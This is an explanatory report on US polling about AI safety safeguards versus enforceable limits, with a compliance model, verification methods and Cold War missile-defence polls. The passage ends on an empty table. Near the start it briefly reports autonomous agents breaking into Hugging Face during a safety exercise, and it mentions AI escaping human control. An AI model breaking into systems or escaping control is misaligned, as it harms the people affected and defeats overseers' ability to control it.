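# Public support for technical AI safeguards versus enforceable limits on AI development

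## Technical safeguards, enforceable limits and the question of trust

Artificial intelligence can do harm when people misuse it and when it acts in ways its makers did not intend. There are two broad ways to reduce the danger. A technical safeguard is an engineering measure that makes AI safer and that one country or company can adopt without relying on a rival's promise, such as a dependable off switch for the most powerful systems. An enforceable limit is a binding rule on what anyone may build or release, set by national law or international agreement, with a penalty or other response if someone breaks it. One example would be a law against building any system more powerful than today's until research shows the stronger ones to be safe. Both examples come from *AI Toplines* (2026), the full results of a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, a US research and polling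 group.

Technical safeguards require trust in AI companies, while enforceable limits require trust in foreign governments. A company can install an off switch regardless of what China does, but a ban in one country does not stop development in others, and a treaty works only while its parties comply. Two people who are equally worried about AI may therefore disagree, with one preferring safeguards because she distrusts foreign governments and the other preferring limits because he distrusts the companies. Surveys rarely present the choice this way, and most of the evidence on public preferences needs some interpretation.

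The choice between technical safeguards and enforceable limits has become pressing in late 2026. Nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, and the United States and China have since agreed to warn each other of such incidents. But in November Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

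### Five kinds of proposal

"Safeguard or limit" is too coarse for sorting actual proposals, because many of them mix the two. Five kinds cover most of the ground.

| Kind of proposal | Who must act | Who enforces it | If a rival country does not comply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary safeguard | An AI developer | Nobody outside the company | It still makes that developer's systems safer |
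| Defensive technology | Whoever wants the protection | Nobody; people build it for their own use | It still works, until attackers find a way round it |
| Safeguard required by national law | Legislators, then developers | A national regulator and the courts | It still binds developers at home |
| National cap or pause | Legislators, then developers | A national regulator and the courts | It still holds at home, but the country may lose its lead |
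| International agreement | Several governments | The parties themselves, by inspecting, retaliating or withdrawing | A mutual limit loses most of its point |

The AI Policy Institute's "company-led safety standards" are a purely voluntary safeguard. Companies write their own standards, follow them and judge for themselves whether they have met them. This approach relies heavily on the companies, though not on the Chinese government. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the US policy institute RAND that has not been peer reviewed, cites cases in which leading developers fell short of their commitments to invest in safety or rushed products out.

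Defensive technology protects against other people's systems, not one's own. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) recounts that in April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in widely used software, only to a vetted group of defensive partners. A partner who finds a weakness first can repair it, and the repair holds against any attacker, including one who has signed no agreement. Keeping the model from everybody else was also a voluntary safeguard. The Strategic Defense Initiative, the missile-defence research programme that Ronald Reagan announced in 1983, was a Cold War counterpart. Defensive technology can also become an argument against limits, because anyone who believes that defence depends on staying ahead has a reason to oppose a pause. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American laboratories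 must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

A required safeguard combines technical protection with state enforcement. Under what the AI Policy Institute calls "regulatory guardrails", the law would oblige developers to build protections into their most advanced models, including protections against use for bioweapons and against escape from human control. Choosing this option therefore does not show whether a respondent prefers engineering or law. An American model that refuses to help with a bioweapon is safer than one that helps, even if a determined terrorist could then try a foreign model that does not comply. Opponents still raise foreign competition because compliance takes time and money. Baker and colleagues describe lawmakers in both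 the United States and China backing away from more ambitious rules for fear of falling behind.

Dependence on rivals becomes a serious problem for national caps and pauses, though not in every case. A pause at home lowers the chance of an accident there but may do little to reduce the total risk. Baker and colleagues give the example of a system that, if its developers were careless about security, could help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction or escape control and cause damage worldwide. A country that holds back while its rival builds such a system gives up its position and remains exposed to the harm. But this argument applies only if the country's lead is both valuable and small. A country far ahead could pause for some months and still be ahead, and a cap on systems with little military or commercial value would not weaken its position.

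In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43% of Americans say it is extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, most respondents want the country to develop AI faster than China, but the prevailing view is also that development should slow down. The United States can do both only if it is far enough ahead to slow down and stay ahead, or if China slows down as well.

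International agreements are the only kind in which the parties must rely on each other to comply, because no world authority can fine a government that cheats. The harm from a breach depends on what the parties promised. Bessent expects the new US-China dialogue to cover testing methods and a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If one side shirks, the other loses some information, but the honest party could lose far more if the two had agreed to cap the size of their models and the other secretly exceeded the cap.

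Question wording often hides that difference. The AI Policy Institute asked about working with other countries on "shared safety standards", and 55% were in favour and 26% against. In the question, supporters argued for coordinating with allies, while opponents argued that China would carry on without restrictions. Because the question was about common standards among allies, the result is not evidence of support for a treaty that limits what both China and the United States may build.

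### What verification changes

A government can enter a treaty without taking a rival's word if it can verify compliance through inspection, monitoring or technical means. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations. If each side can catch the other's violations early enough to respond, neither has to believe in the other's good faith. Each still has to trust its inspectors, its instruments and its own willingness to act on what they find, but much of this trust is in people and equipment that a government can choose and test.

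Verification also blurs the line between technical safeguards and enforceable limits, because it is partly an engineering task. A monitoring device on a cluster of AI chips, for example, is technology designed to enforce a limit. A voter who likes technical solutions and dislikes promises could consistently favour a treaty with good monitoring technology and oppose the same treaty without it. If a poll question doesn't mention verification, it measures how people react to a promise that nobody can check.

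Baker and colleagues say that many of the technologies needed for verification have yet to be built or stress-tested, while Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access, such as inspection of data centres, can often substitute for them. Inspections can also help domestic regulators, who would otherwise have to rely on an operator's own report. But verification shows only whether a party obeys a rule. A state might prove that it trained a model with less computing power than the agreed ceiling, and the model might still be dangerous. Baker and colleagues treat the choice of effective rules as a separate, unsolved problem.

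### Trust in rivals, companies and governments

Polls about trust and AI measure at least three things, and it is easy to quote one as though it were another.

In Pew Research Center's *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, 13% of Americans trust China to regulate AI effectively and 76% do not. Distrust is also broad elsewhere, with a median of 60% across 25 countries. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) puts the non-US part of the survey at 28,333 interviews between January and April. The 13% figure probably reflects general suspicion of China, but it does not measure how many Americans would expect China to break a pact that inspectors could check. A government could regulate its own companies strictly and still cheat on a treaty, or it could be sincere about the treaty but unable to control its companies.

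Measured trust in one's own government varies with the survey and its wording. The same Pew survey found Americans split, with 44% trusting the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% not. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), also from Pew, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the government to do so in February 2026, up from 62% in 2024. The time between the surveys and the change in wording from "trust" to "confidence" may explain much of the difference between 47% and 67%. Americans are also less trusting than most. Pew Research Center's *Trust in own country to regulate use of AI* reports a median of 55% who trust their own country, with India at 89% and Greece at 22%.

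About six in ten Americans are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly, according to Gottfried and colleagues.

Each kind of distrust is relevant to different proposals. People who distrust companies have a reason to prefer law to voluntary safeguards, while those who distrust their own government have a reason to doubt both required safeguards and national caps. Distrust of China is relevant to treaties and to pauses that would give up a US lead, but it has little bearing on whether Congress should require safety testing.

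Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including China and the United States. Agreement that AI requires regulation was significantly associated with seeing AI as a high risk, but not with trust in technology firms or trust in government. These are correlations, and "requires regulation" is vague, but they are a reason for caution about inferring policy preferences from answers about trust, since people can want rules from a government they think will enforce them badly.

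### How to read the surveys

The simplest format is the single-proposal question, in which the pollster describes one policy and asks whether respondents support or oppose it. The AI Policy Institute asked about a formal safety review of advanced models this way, with a sentence or two of argument on each side, and found 65% in favour and 19% against. Such a question measures whether people accept a policy but not what they would give up for it, and a respondent may support several policies that compete with one another. Answers are least informative when the question mentions no drawbacks. In the same survey, 86% agreed that there should be a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, but the pollster did not specify who would build or enforce it, or how it would affect performance.

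In a forced choice, people must pick between two or more competing policies, usually with a "not sure" option. This is closer to the decision a legislature faces, but a policy's support depends on the alternatives offered. When the AI Policy Institute asked people to choose between a ban on local data centres and data centres with no AI-specific rules, the ban won by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems were subject to guardrails, the same ban lost by 47% to 38%, so a campaigner could truthfully quote either result. Because those guardrails also included job protections such as worker retraining, it is unclear how much of the shift was about AI safety.

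A conjoint experiment avoids that problem. Lundgren and Tallberg showed people pairs of invented regulatory proposals and recorded which one they chose. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, put either government or technology firms in charge, and applied at either the national or international level. The researchers varied these features at random. Because safety-first and innovation-first proposals were equally likely to come with international rules or company control, the difference in how often people chose them is the effect of putting safety first. Across all seven countries, that difference was 12 percentage points, with people choosing safety-first proposals roughly 56% of the time and innovation-first proposals 44%. The experiment can isolate the effects only of the features it included. "International" did not mean a treaty with a rival, and no proposal mentioned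 verification.

These figures all have sampling error, the chance difference between the people surveyed and the population they represent. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the usual 95% margin, in percentage points, is at most about 98 divided by the square root of *n*. That gives 3.1 points for the AI Policy Institute's 1,007 voters and 2.2 for the CBS News sample. The published margins are 4.2 and 2.5, presumably because weighting a sample to match the population makes its estimates less precise. Margins are larger for subgroups, and for the AI Policy Institute's roughly 339 Republicans the margin is more than five points. The institute calls partisan differences on its main safety items negligible. Its off switch figures were 88% for Democrats and 83% for Republicans, but with samples of that size the true gap could be zero or ten points.

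The margin of error also assumes random selection, which many AI polls do not use. The AI Policy Institute drew its respondents from online opt-in panels, whose members sign up to take surveys, and weighted them by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting can correct imbalances in those traits but not in traits the pollster has not measured. People who regularly answer web surveys may well differ from others in how comfortable they are with technology, which could skew their answers about AI. The institute replies that the polling firm YouGov repeated some of its questions in 2023 and got similar answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but YouGov also relies on an opt-in panel and could share the same bias. Pew recruits its American panel by randomly sampling home addresses, so its figures deserve more weight where the two kinds of survey disagree.

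A sponsor's interest also matters, mostly through the choice of questions, the wording and the headline. The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire, and "guardrails" is a friendlier word than "restrictions". The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that nearly three-quarters of US adults support "slow, heavily regulated" development. That phrase combines a slower pace with stricter rules, so it is unclear which of the two people wanted. A finding is more persuasive if a sponsor with a different interest gets a similar answer. The Special Competitive Studies Project promotes American technological competitiveness, and in a survey it ran with Gallup, 80% of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. The group had no obvious reason to seek this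 result, which makes it more persuasive, even though the question did not specify the rules.

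## When an agreement is worth the risk that a rival cheats

A small model shows how likely a rival must be to comply for an agreement to be better than a domestic safeguard. All its numbers are invented, so they illustrate which beliefs affect the choice and by how much, but do not estimate the risk from any real AI programme.

### A model with two countries

Suppose two countries each have a 10% chance of causing a disaster that would harm both. If the two risks are independent, the chance of avoiding disaster is 0.90 × 0.90, or 81%, so the total risk is 19%.

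The home country has a safeguard that would halve its own risk to 5%. Adopting it would reduce the total risk to 14.5% (1 − 0.95 × 0.90), whatever the rival does. Alternatively, both countries could agree to limit their AI development. If both comply, each country's risk halves and the total is 9.75% (1 − 0.95 × 0.95). The rival's compliance therefore lowers the total risk by 4.75 percentage points.

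If the rival cheats, the total stays at 14.5%, the same as with the safeguard, but the home country has also held back while the rival pressed on. Call the cost of falling behind *L* and measure it in percentage points of disaster risk, so that *L* = 5 means the home government minds falling behind as much as it would mind five more points of risk. If *q* is the chance that the rival complies, signing gains 4.75 points with probability *q* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *q*. The agreement is better when

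*q* > *L* / (4.75 + *L*)

For *L* = 5, the rival must be at least 51% likely to comply.

Now suppose inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the home country to avoid 80% of that loss. *L* falls from 5 to 1, and the threshold falls to 17%. Someone who thinks the rival has a 20% chance of keeping its word should turn down the unverified agreement and accept the verified one.

A published safeguard can also spread without an agreement, since the rival doesn't want a disaster either. If there is a 30% chance that the rival would copy it, relying on the safeguard lowers the expected risk to about 13.1%. The agreement has to bring the risk below that figure, which raises the threshold from 51% to 66%.

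The table gives the lowest chance of compliance at which the agreement is the better choice, for three values of *L*.

| Cost of falling behind (*L*) | No verification | Verification avoids 80% of the loss | No verification, and a 30% chance that the rival copies the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 17% | 4% | 42% |
| 5 points | 51% | 17% | 66% |
| 20 points | 81% | 46% | 87% |

Two people could agree that the rival is as likely to cheat as to comply and still disagree about the treaty, because one puts *L* at 1 and the other at 20. A poll question about trust in a rival at best measures *q*.

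The model leaves out a good deal. The home country could both adopt the safeguard and sign the agreement, which will often be sensible. The safeguard might fail, or slow development enough to be a disadvantage. Inspection costs money and can expose secrets. The two risks may be unequal, or they may be linked, for instance if both countries rely on the same faulty design. A party can also cheat a little instead of completely. The model excludes AI's benefits, which a limit would delay. It also treats *q* as a fixed number, which is probably its most serious omission, because a real rival would decide whether to cheat by weighing what it would gain and whether anyone would notice.

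### Whether the rival would want to cheat

A rival that breaks the agreement adds 4.75 points of disaster risk for itself as well as for the home country. If it fears the disaster as much as the home country does, it gains from cheating only when the lead is worth more than 4.75 points to it. It then gains even if the home country complies, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma. When the lead is worth less, each country would keep the agreement if it were sure the other would, so the obstacle is suspicion. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

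Published work on the AI race is divided over whether it is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. It defines a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a country that slows down alone to improve safety loses security immediately, while the danger from uncontrolled AI comes later. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma, because the race is so dangerous that both sides would prefer mutual restraint to winning. In that case, verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. The disagreement is about how the benefit of winning compares with the danger of racing, and nobody has measured either. A government will probably see a prisoner's dilemma unless it expects to lose control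 of the winning system.

Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the risk of being caught can deter a rival from cheating. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives each country an illustrative payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other side fails to respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, both countries race. Cheating is therefore worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average, where *p* is the probability of being caught in time. This falls to 2.5 when *p* is about 32%, so a rival would gain nothing by cheating even if inspectors missed two violations in three.

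The detection rate needed to deter cheating depends on how much a rival gains by it. If an unanswered advance were worth 10 instead of 3.2, inspectors would have to catch about 83% of violations rather than 32%. A 32% detection rate also offers little protection against a rival that cheats anyway, because a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time.

The honest country has to detect cheating while it can still respond, and Gan's main finding is that this period shrinks as a pause goes on. In his scenario, a country six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a paused leader, partly because it has less to copy as it gets closer. But both countries keep acquiring computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. It would need 8.6 months if it began after one year of compliance and 5.7 months if it began after two. Inspectors would therefore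 have to work faster, at greater expense. Each country gains 1.5 by cooperating, and monitoring reduces that gain by about 0.86 at the start of the pause. By month 18.9 monitoring uses up the entire gain, so neither country has a reason to stay in the agreement.

Verified safety research on both sides extends that date to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. Doubling the cost rules out the agreement from the start. These dates are as hypothetical as the payoffs, but they raise a concern about plans such as the AI Futures Project's five-year pause, because a promise to detect cheating within a year may be adequate when a treaty is signed but useless two years later.

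The size of the lead that a cheat can build also matters. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes judging agreements by how much the first country to defect improves its chance of winning the race. The paper concludes that an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable, even though a party could abandon it suddenly, because a defector would find it harder to build a large lead.

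### The appeal of protection that needs no promise

Americans had much of this argument in the 1980s, when the choice was between missile defence and arms treaties. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space*, opposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but they thought Reagan had correctly sensed its appeal to voters. SDI promised to remove the threat of nuclear attack through American inventiveness, without having to persuade the Soviet Union to accept arms control.

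The libertarian magazine Reason made the case for such protection in *Don't Trade SDI—For Anything*, after Reagan refused to give up SDI in exchange for missile cuts at the 1986 Reykjavik summit. The article argued that American satellites could count missile silos but not missiles hidden elsewhere, and that if each side scrapped 5,000 warheads but the Soviet Union secretly kept 100 missiles, the Soviet Union would have absolute superiority. In the model, deeper cuts raise *L*, so each side needs more confidence in the other to agree to them, even though they remove more of the danger.

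One reply is that a safeguard on a country's own systems does not reduce the risk from a rival's systems. In the model, a perfect safeguard at home would still leave a total risk of 10%, slightly more than the 9.75% that remains when both sides keep an agreement but their efforts are imperfect. This objection does not apply to defensive technology that works, but engineering projects can fall short, as agreements can. Promoters of one early space-defence plan put its cost at about $24 billion. When the Pentagon's advanced research agency examined the plan, it expected acquisition alone to cost $200 billion to $300 billion.

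### When one side's defence looks threatening

A country that tries to make itself safer can frighten its rival into a response that leaves both worse off. Gan takes this idea, the security dilemma, from the political scientist Robert Jervis. A country with both a missile shield and a large arsenal, for example, could strike first and rely on the shield to stop its enemy's remaining missiles. The enemy might therefore see the shield as preparation for an attack, even if its builders wanted only protection. Reagan acknowledged the problem when he announced SDI, and he offered to share the technology with the Soviet Union. Lakoff and York cite a warning from Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, that defending cities could provoke a build-up so large that a war would kill more people than it would have without the defences.

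The same effect can occur in the model. Suppose the home country halves its own risk, but the rival becomes alarmed, rushes its programme and raises its risk from 10% to 15%. The total risk is then 19.25%, slightly higher than if the home country had done nothing.

Supporters of missile defence reply that rivals arm for reasons of their own. NIPP (2021), a US defence policy institute, points out that supporters of the 1972 ABM Treaty expected American restraint on missile defence to end further Soviet missile deployments, and argues that the Soviet Union did not reciprocate. Spring (2000), in *Myths About Missile Defense and the Arms Race*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, disputes the claim that a national missile defence would inevitably cause an arms race. NIPP's example is good evidence that one country's restraint doesn't guarantee another's, but weaker evidence that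 defences are harmless, because a rival could ignore restraint and still respond to a build-up.

How far the dilemma applies to AI depends on the safeguard. A dependable off switch for a country's own models gives a rival nothing to fear. But a model that finds software flaws so that defenders can repair them could also help its owner attack, and a rival would have difficulty telling which use the owner intended.

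### The fallacy of the last move

Lakoff and York call it "a patent fallacy" to suppose that a technological arms race can have a last move. When the Soviet Union deployed missile defences in the 1960s, the United States responded in part by putting several warheads on each missile. The Soviet Union did the same, and the cost of each warhead fell. A defence that could stop one decade's weapons might therefore be of little use against the next decade's. Lakoff and York contrast SDI with the Apollo moon programme, whose engineers had to overcome natural obstacles but had no opponent trying to defeat them.

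*Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, questions the old assumption that any adversary can quickly develop decoys good enough to defeat a missile defence, and cites the growing number of interceptions in combat as a reason to reconsider it. A defence can also be worth having even if an adversary can respond to it. Reason claimed that a crude system intercepting 50% to 60% of warheads would force the Soviet Union to double its arsenal merely to preserve its position, at a cost it could hardly afford. That argument depends on relative cost, and Victor Reis, a White House science official, had already reported that countering a space-based defence would be much easier than building one.

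Cyber defence faces opponents who will study it and look for a way round it. A measure that prevents accidents in a company's own AI systems is more like the Apollo programme, because no opponent is trying to defeat it, at least until those systems are capable enough to work round it themselves.

Limits also have to withstand countermeasures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists more efficient algorithms and training spread over several sites among the main threats to rules based on computing power. A ceiling on computing power that prevents dangerous models today might not prevent them after a few years of better algorithms, and negotiators would then have to revise it.

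### Hope as a reason to postpone limits

The hope of a technical solution may also weaken support for limits before the technology exists. Lakoff and York warned that it would be the gravest folly to let "the mere hope for a shield in space" prevent deep cuts in nuclear weapons. The model shows how this could happen. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 30% chance that the rival will copy a safeguard, when the true chance is zero. She will demand a 66% chance that the rival complies, when 51% would be enough. If the true chance of compliance is 60%, she will reject an agreement that would have made her safer.

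Losing interest in limits isn't always a mistake, however. If the rival were certain to copy the safeguard, the threshold would be 100%, because the agreement would add only the risk of falling behind. Whether a voter is right to wait depends on how realistic her hopes for the technology are.

The opposing view is that a technical programme can help bring limits about. The physicist Wolfgang Panofsky criticised SDI for raising false hopes. In *The Strategic Defense Initiative*, Panofsky (1985) reported two rival claims, that the programme had brought the Soviet Union back to the negotiating table and that it made an arms agreement impossible. Lakoff and York, who were also critical of the programme, judged in 1989 that it had stimulated negotiations. Paul Nitze, Reagan's arms control adviser, thought that SDI and arms reductions naturally complemented each other. A defence can also insure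 against cheating, since a shield able to stop 100 hidden missiles makes it safer to scrap 5,000 warheads. In the model, this insurance lowers *L* and makes the agreement easier to accept.

Both sides could be right, because a programme might give negotiators something to bargain with and also persuade voters that bargaining is unnecessary. Researchers need an experiment to separate the programme's effect on voters from that of other events at the time.

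### What inspectors could check, and what is not ready

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI agreement into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that a country's declared AI work is what the country says it is, and that the country is doing no undeclared work, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The analysis covers only activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

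Ansari rates the readiness of 20 hardware methods using published research, and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree. The table combines some of these ratings with assessments by Baker and colleagues and by Scher and Thiergart.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint monitoring of data-centre gates and perimeters | Chips entering or leaving | Feasible in under two years (Scher and Thiergart) | Covers known sites only |
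| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | How many chips a customer used, and for how long | Available now (Ansari) | Misses private data centres and work split among providers |
| Power and heat measurements | Large clusters of chips, including undeclared ones | Available now for rough detection (Ansari) | Cannot by itself tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any kind of violation | Close to ready (Baker and colleagues) | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
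| Network taps and sensors attached to chips | Whether chips did the declared work | Needs research (Baker and colleagues) | Probably possible to evade for now |
| Meters built into chips | Total computing work done | Needs research (Ansari) | No working prototypes |

Physical checks are the most developed. Inspectors at the gates can keep count of chips without learning what the chips compute, and START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, is a precedent for such continuous monitoring. Cameras inside the building would show whether anyone was adding, removing or altering chips. Data centres already have cameras, though Scher and Thiergart expect international inspectors to want to install their own. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors visit only the largest clusters and examine randomly chosen chips or racks for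 signs of tampering, which would help protect trade secrets. A unique identity number for each chip would make these inspections easier.

Governments would first have to let the inspectors in. Soviet objections to on-site inspection held up arms control for years, and the agreements of the early 1970s relied on satellites and other intelligence instead. A draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require its parties to accept continuous on-site checks of all chip use at declared clusters. They might also have to restrict the connections between chips, so that a cluster could run existing models but not train forbidden ones.

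It is harder to find out what a chip is doing than where it is. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. The operators in that test were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested the method against operators who are. Nobody has published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use, either. Scher and Thiergart add that such estimates become difficult when a data centre mixes old and new chips, or AI chips with other kinds.

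Researchers have begun to develop ways to check what AI chips are being used for. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip to check declared work, including cases where training is hidden inside work declared as serving users. This is the right sort of test, but one chip in a laboratory is very different from a data centre with thousands. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data passing through a cluster without relying on a processor that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from this raw record whether the declaration was true and whether the work broke the rules.

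Hardware attestation, in which a chip produces a cryptographically signed record of the software it runs or the work it does, could eventually offer the clearest evidence of compliance. Some of the necessary security features are already common because they protect customers from hackers. Baker and colleagues caution that under a treaty these features would have to withstand a government determined to cheat, and that a country might not trust chips from a rival's supplier. Nvidia's H100 chips already count their own operations, but Ansari considers these counters a weak basis for a treaty because they were designed to find faults and an operator can access them through the chip's control software.

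Ansari cites an estimate that purpose-built meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. Such meters are practical because so few companies make advanced chips, but Ansari warns that this concentration may not last much longer than the development work. He also argues that it is enough for inspectors to be able to detect tampering with governance hardware, even if the hardware can't prevent it. International nuclear inspectors apply the same standard.

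According to these assessments, inspectors could within about two years have useful ways to verify an agreement on how many chips each country may operate at declared sites. To verify an agreement on what those chips may train, they would for some time have to depend heavily on employees willing to talk and on intelligence agencies.

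## Polls on missile defence and arms treaties, 1945 to 1986

For forty years, American pollsters asked about nuclear weapons, a danger that engineers might block or governments might limit by treaty. *Public Attitudes Towards Active Defense* (Graham, 1986) collects 74 national and 5 state polls on defences against these weapons, taken between December 1945 and November 1985, and includes the wording of each question. Most Americans in these polls wanted a defence, and most also wanted agreements with the Soviet Union. When pollsters made them choose, the majority sometimes chose defence and sometimes agreements, even within a single month.

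### Early confidence in a defence

In December 1945, four months after Hiroshima, the National Opinion Research Center told people that "General Arnold and many scientists" saw no real defence against a surprise atomic attack, and asked what they thought. In response, 69% said there was no defence and 11% said there was. Six months later, 54% of respondents to another survey said the United States would "work out an effective defense" before other nations could use the bomb, and 19% said it would not. The later question did not mention experts. It was also about the future, so people could consistently have believed that no defence existed yet and that the United States would develop one.

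Optimism about a future defence lasted. In November 1949, a few months after the first Soviet atomic test, 60% told Gallup that scientists would develop a defence within ten years. This majority was less firm than it looks. In a June 1946 survey that left more room for doubt, only 35% expected a defence before other countries learned to make the bomb, while another 5% expected one with qualifications and 36% were undecided.

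By 1964 many people believed the defence already existed. In a survey that June, 66% said the United States had anti-missile missiles ready for action, which it did not, and 59% thought the Soviet Union had them too. Respondents also rated a proposal to put such missiles around large cities on a scale from −3 to +3, and 61% gave it the top score. If the missiles could stop nine attackers in ten, 67% gave the top score, compared with 42% if they could stop one in three. Even then, 78% rated the proposal positively.

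### The Safeguard debate

In 1969 Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system that would begin with two American missile bases at a cost of $7 billion. In a June 1968 poll, 68% had rated ABMs around all large American cities as desirable, and 63% of the same sample had rated an agreement with Russia to limit the number of ABMs as desirable. These views were compatible if the limit allowed some defences. But in a March 1972 survey, about seven in ten of those who gave an answer wanted to protect most big cities, far more than the treaty then under negotiation would allow.

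Many people had no opinion about Safeguard itself. In April 1969 Gallup asked for views on the ABM programme only from people who said they had heard of it and had an opinion. Of the whole sample, 23% were in favour, 18% were against, and 59% had not heard of it or had no opinion. That month Harris described Nixon's decision to all its respondents and asked whether they approved; 48% approved and 25% disapproved. Supporters outnumbered opponents in both polls, but the Harris result alone would suggest that about twice as many people had made up their minds to support the system.

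Harris returned to the subject in July with a list of statements. Half the sample agreed that Safeguard was "necessary in order for us to keep up with the Russians", and half agreed that the United States should "concentrate on peaceful arms control" rather than build more systems like it. For each statement, 24% disagreed and 26% were not sure. People could agree with both, and at least half of those who called Safeguard necessary did not reject the arms control statement, because only 24% of the whole sample rejected it. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to inflate agreement with whatever statement the interviewer reads out. In the same poll, 84% agreed that it was better to be "overprepared militarily than to be caught short".

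According to Graham, the small group of people with more than a college education began to turn against the ABM in April 1969, moved further in July and eventually opposed it. He thinks scientists persuaded them that the system would not work. The general public turned against the ABM only in January 1971, when a Harris poll found that 40% wanted to cut spending on it, 32% to keep spending the same and 15% to increase it. The scientists' doubts may have reached the wider public by then, but the question was about spending, and the public had already turned against higher military spending in general by July 1969.

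Support for a negotiated limit was higher and steadier. Harris found 69% in favour of a US-Soviet agreement limiting ABM systems in September 1970, 71% in June 1971 and 74% in February 1972. In June 1972, just after Nixon had signed the ABM Treaty, 79% approved of it and 12% disapproved. Nixon's signature probably raised the last figure, but it cannot have created most of the support, which was already at 69% almost two years earlier. But respondents in the March 1972 survey divided fairly evenly over an agreement to have no ABMs at all.

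### Three polls in one week

Between 7 and 12 April 1983, about two weeks after Ronald Reagan announced SDI, three polling organisations asked Americans about it. CBS News and the New York Times found 67% for it and 25% against. ABC News and the Washington Post found 54% for and 37% against, while Harris found 36% for and 58% against.

Opinion can hardly have moved 31 points in a week. Harris read out several statements, one of which warned of "new and frightening space wars", and then asked about "spending billions of dollars" on a laser and particle-beam system. ABC asked only about "developing such defensive weapons". CBS presented arguments on both sides and asked whether the country should "try to develop" the system. Its arguments included the expense, so mentioning cost does not by itself turn a majority against a project. However, trying to develop something is a small commitment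 and easy to agree to.

Graham found the same pattern in polls from the following two years. Majorities supported SDI when questions emphasised defence in general, but not when they emphasised cost or nuclear weapons. For example, in January 1985 CBS asked whether SDI would make people feel secure or whether "putting nuclear weapons in space" would worry them. Sixty per cent said they would worry and 25% said they would feel secure. Four months later the polling firm Sindlinger asked whether SDI would make the country more or less secure, and 73% said more secure.

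Some supporters of SDI recognised its dangers. In an ABC poll in January 1985, 67% expected the weapons to speed up the arms race, yet more people favoured developing them (49%) than opposed it (44%). The same month, after Los Angeles Times interviewers explained the argument that a country with a shield could attack without fear of retaliation, 56% said that SDI threatened its opponents. In a Harris poll that March, 75% agreed that the Soviet Union would "go all-out" to build new weapons that the United States couldn't defend against. Most respondents therefore accepted both the security dilemma and the likelihood of countermeasures, at least when interviewers put the arguments to them.

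Treaties were just as popular when pollsters asked about them alone. In November 1984, 66% favoured an agreement to outlaw weapons in outer space, which would have prohibited much of SDI. A year later, 61% of the Los Angeles Times sample favoured outlawing all military weapons in space and 58% wanted the United States to develop SDI, so at least 19% must have supported both.

### Shield against treaty

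The table lists questions that set missile defence against an agreement more directly. The results up to 1985 are from Graham. Two later results are from TIME's *Assessing the Summit* (1986), which reports a poll by the firm Yankelovich after Reagan's Reykjavik summit with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Reason reported the Harris result from the same month. The nuclear freeze in the first three rows was a proposal for the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons.

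| Poll | Choice offered | Sided with missile defence | Sided with the agreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
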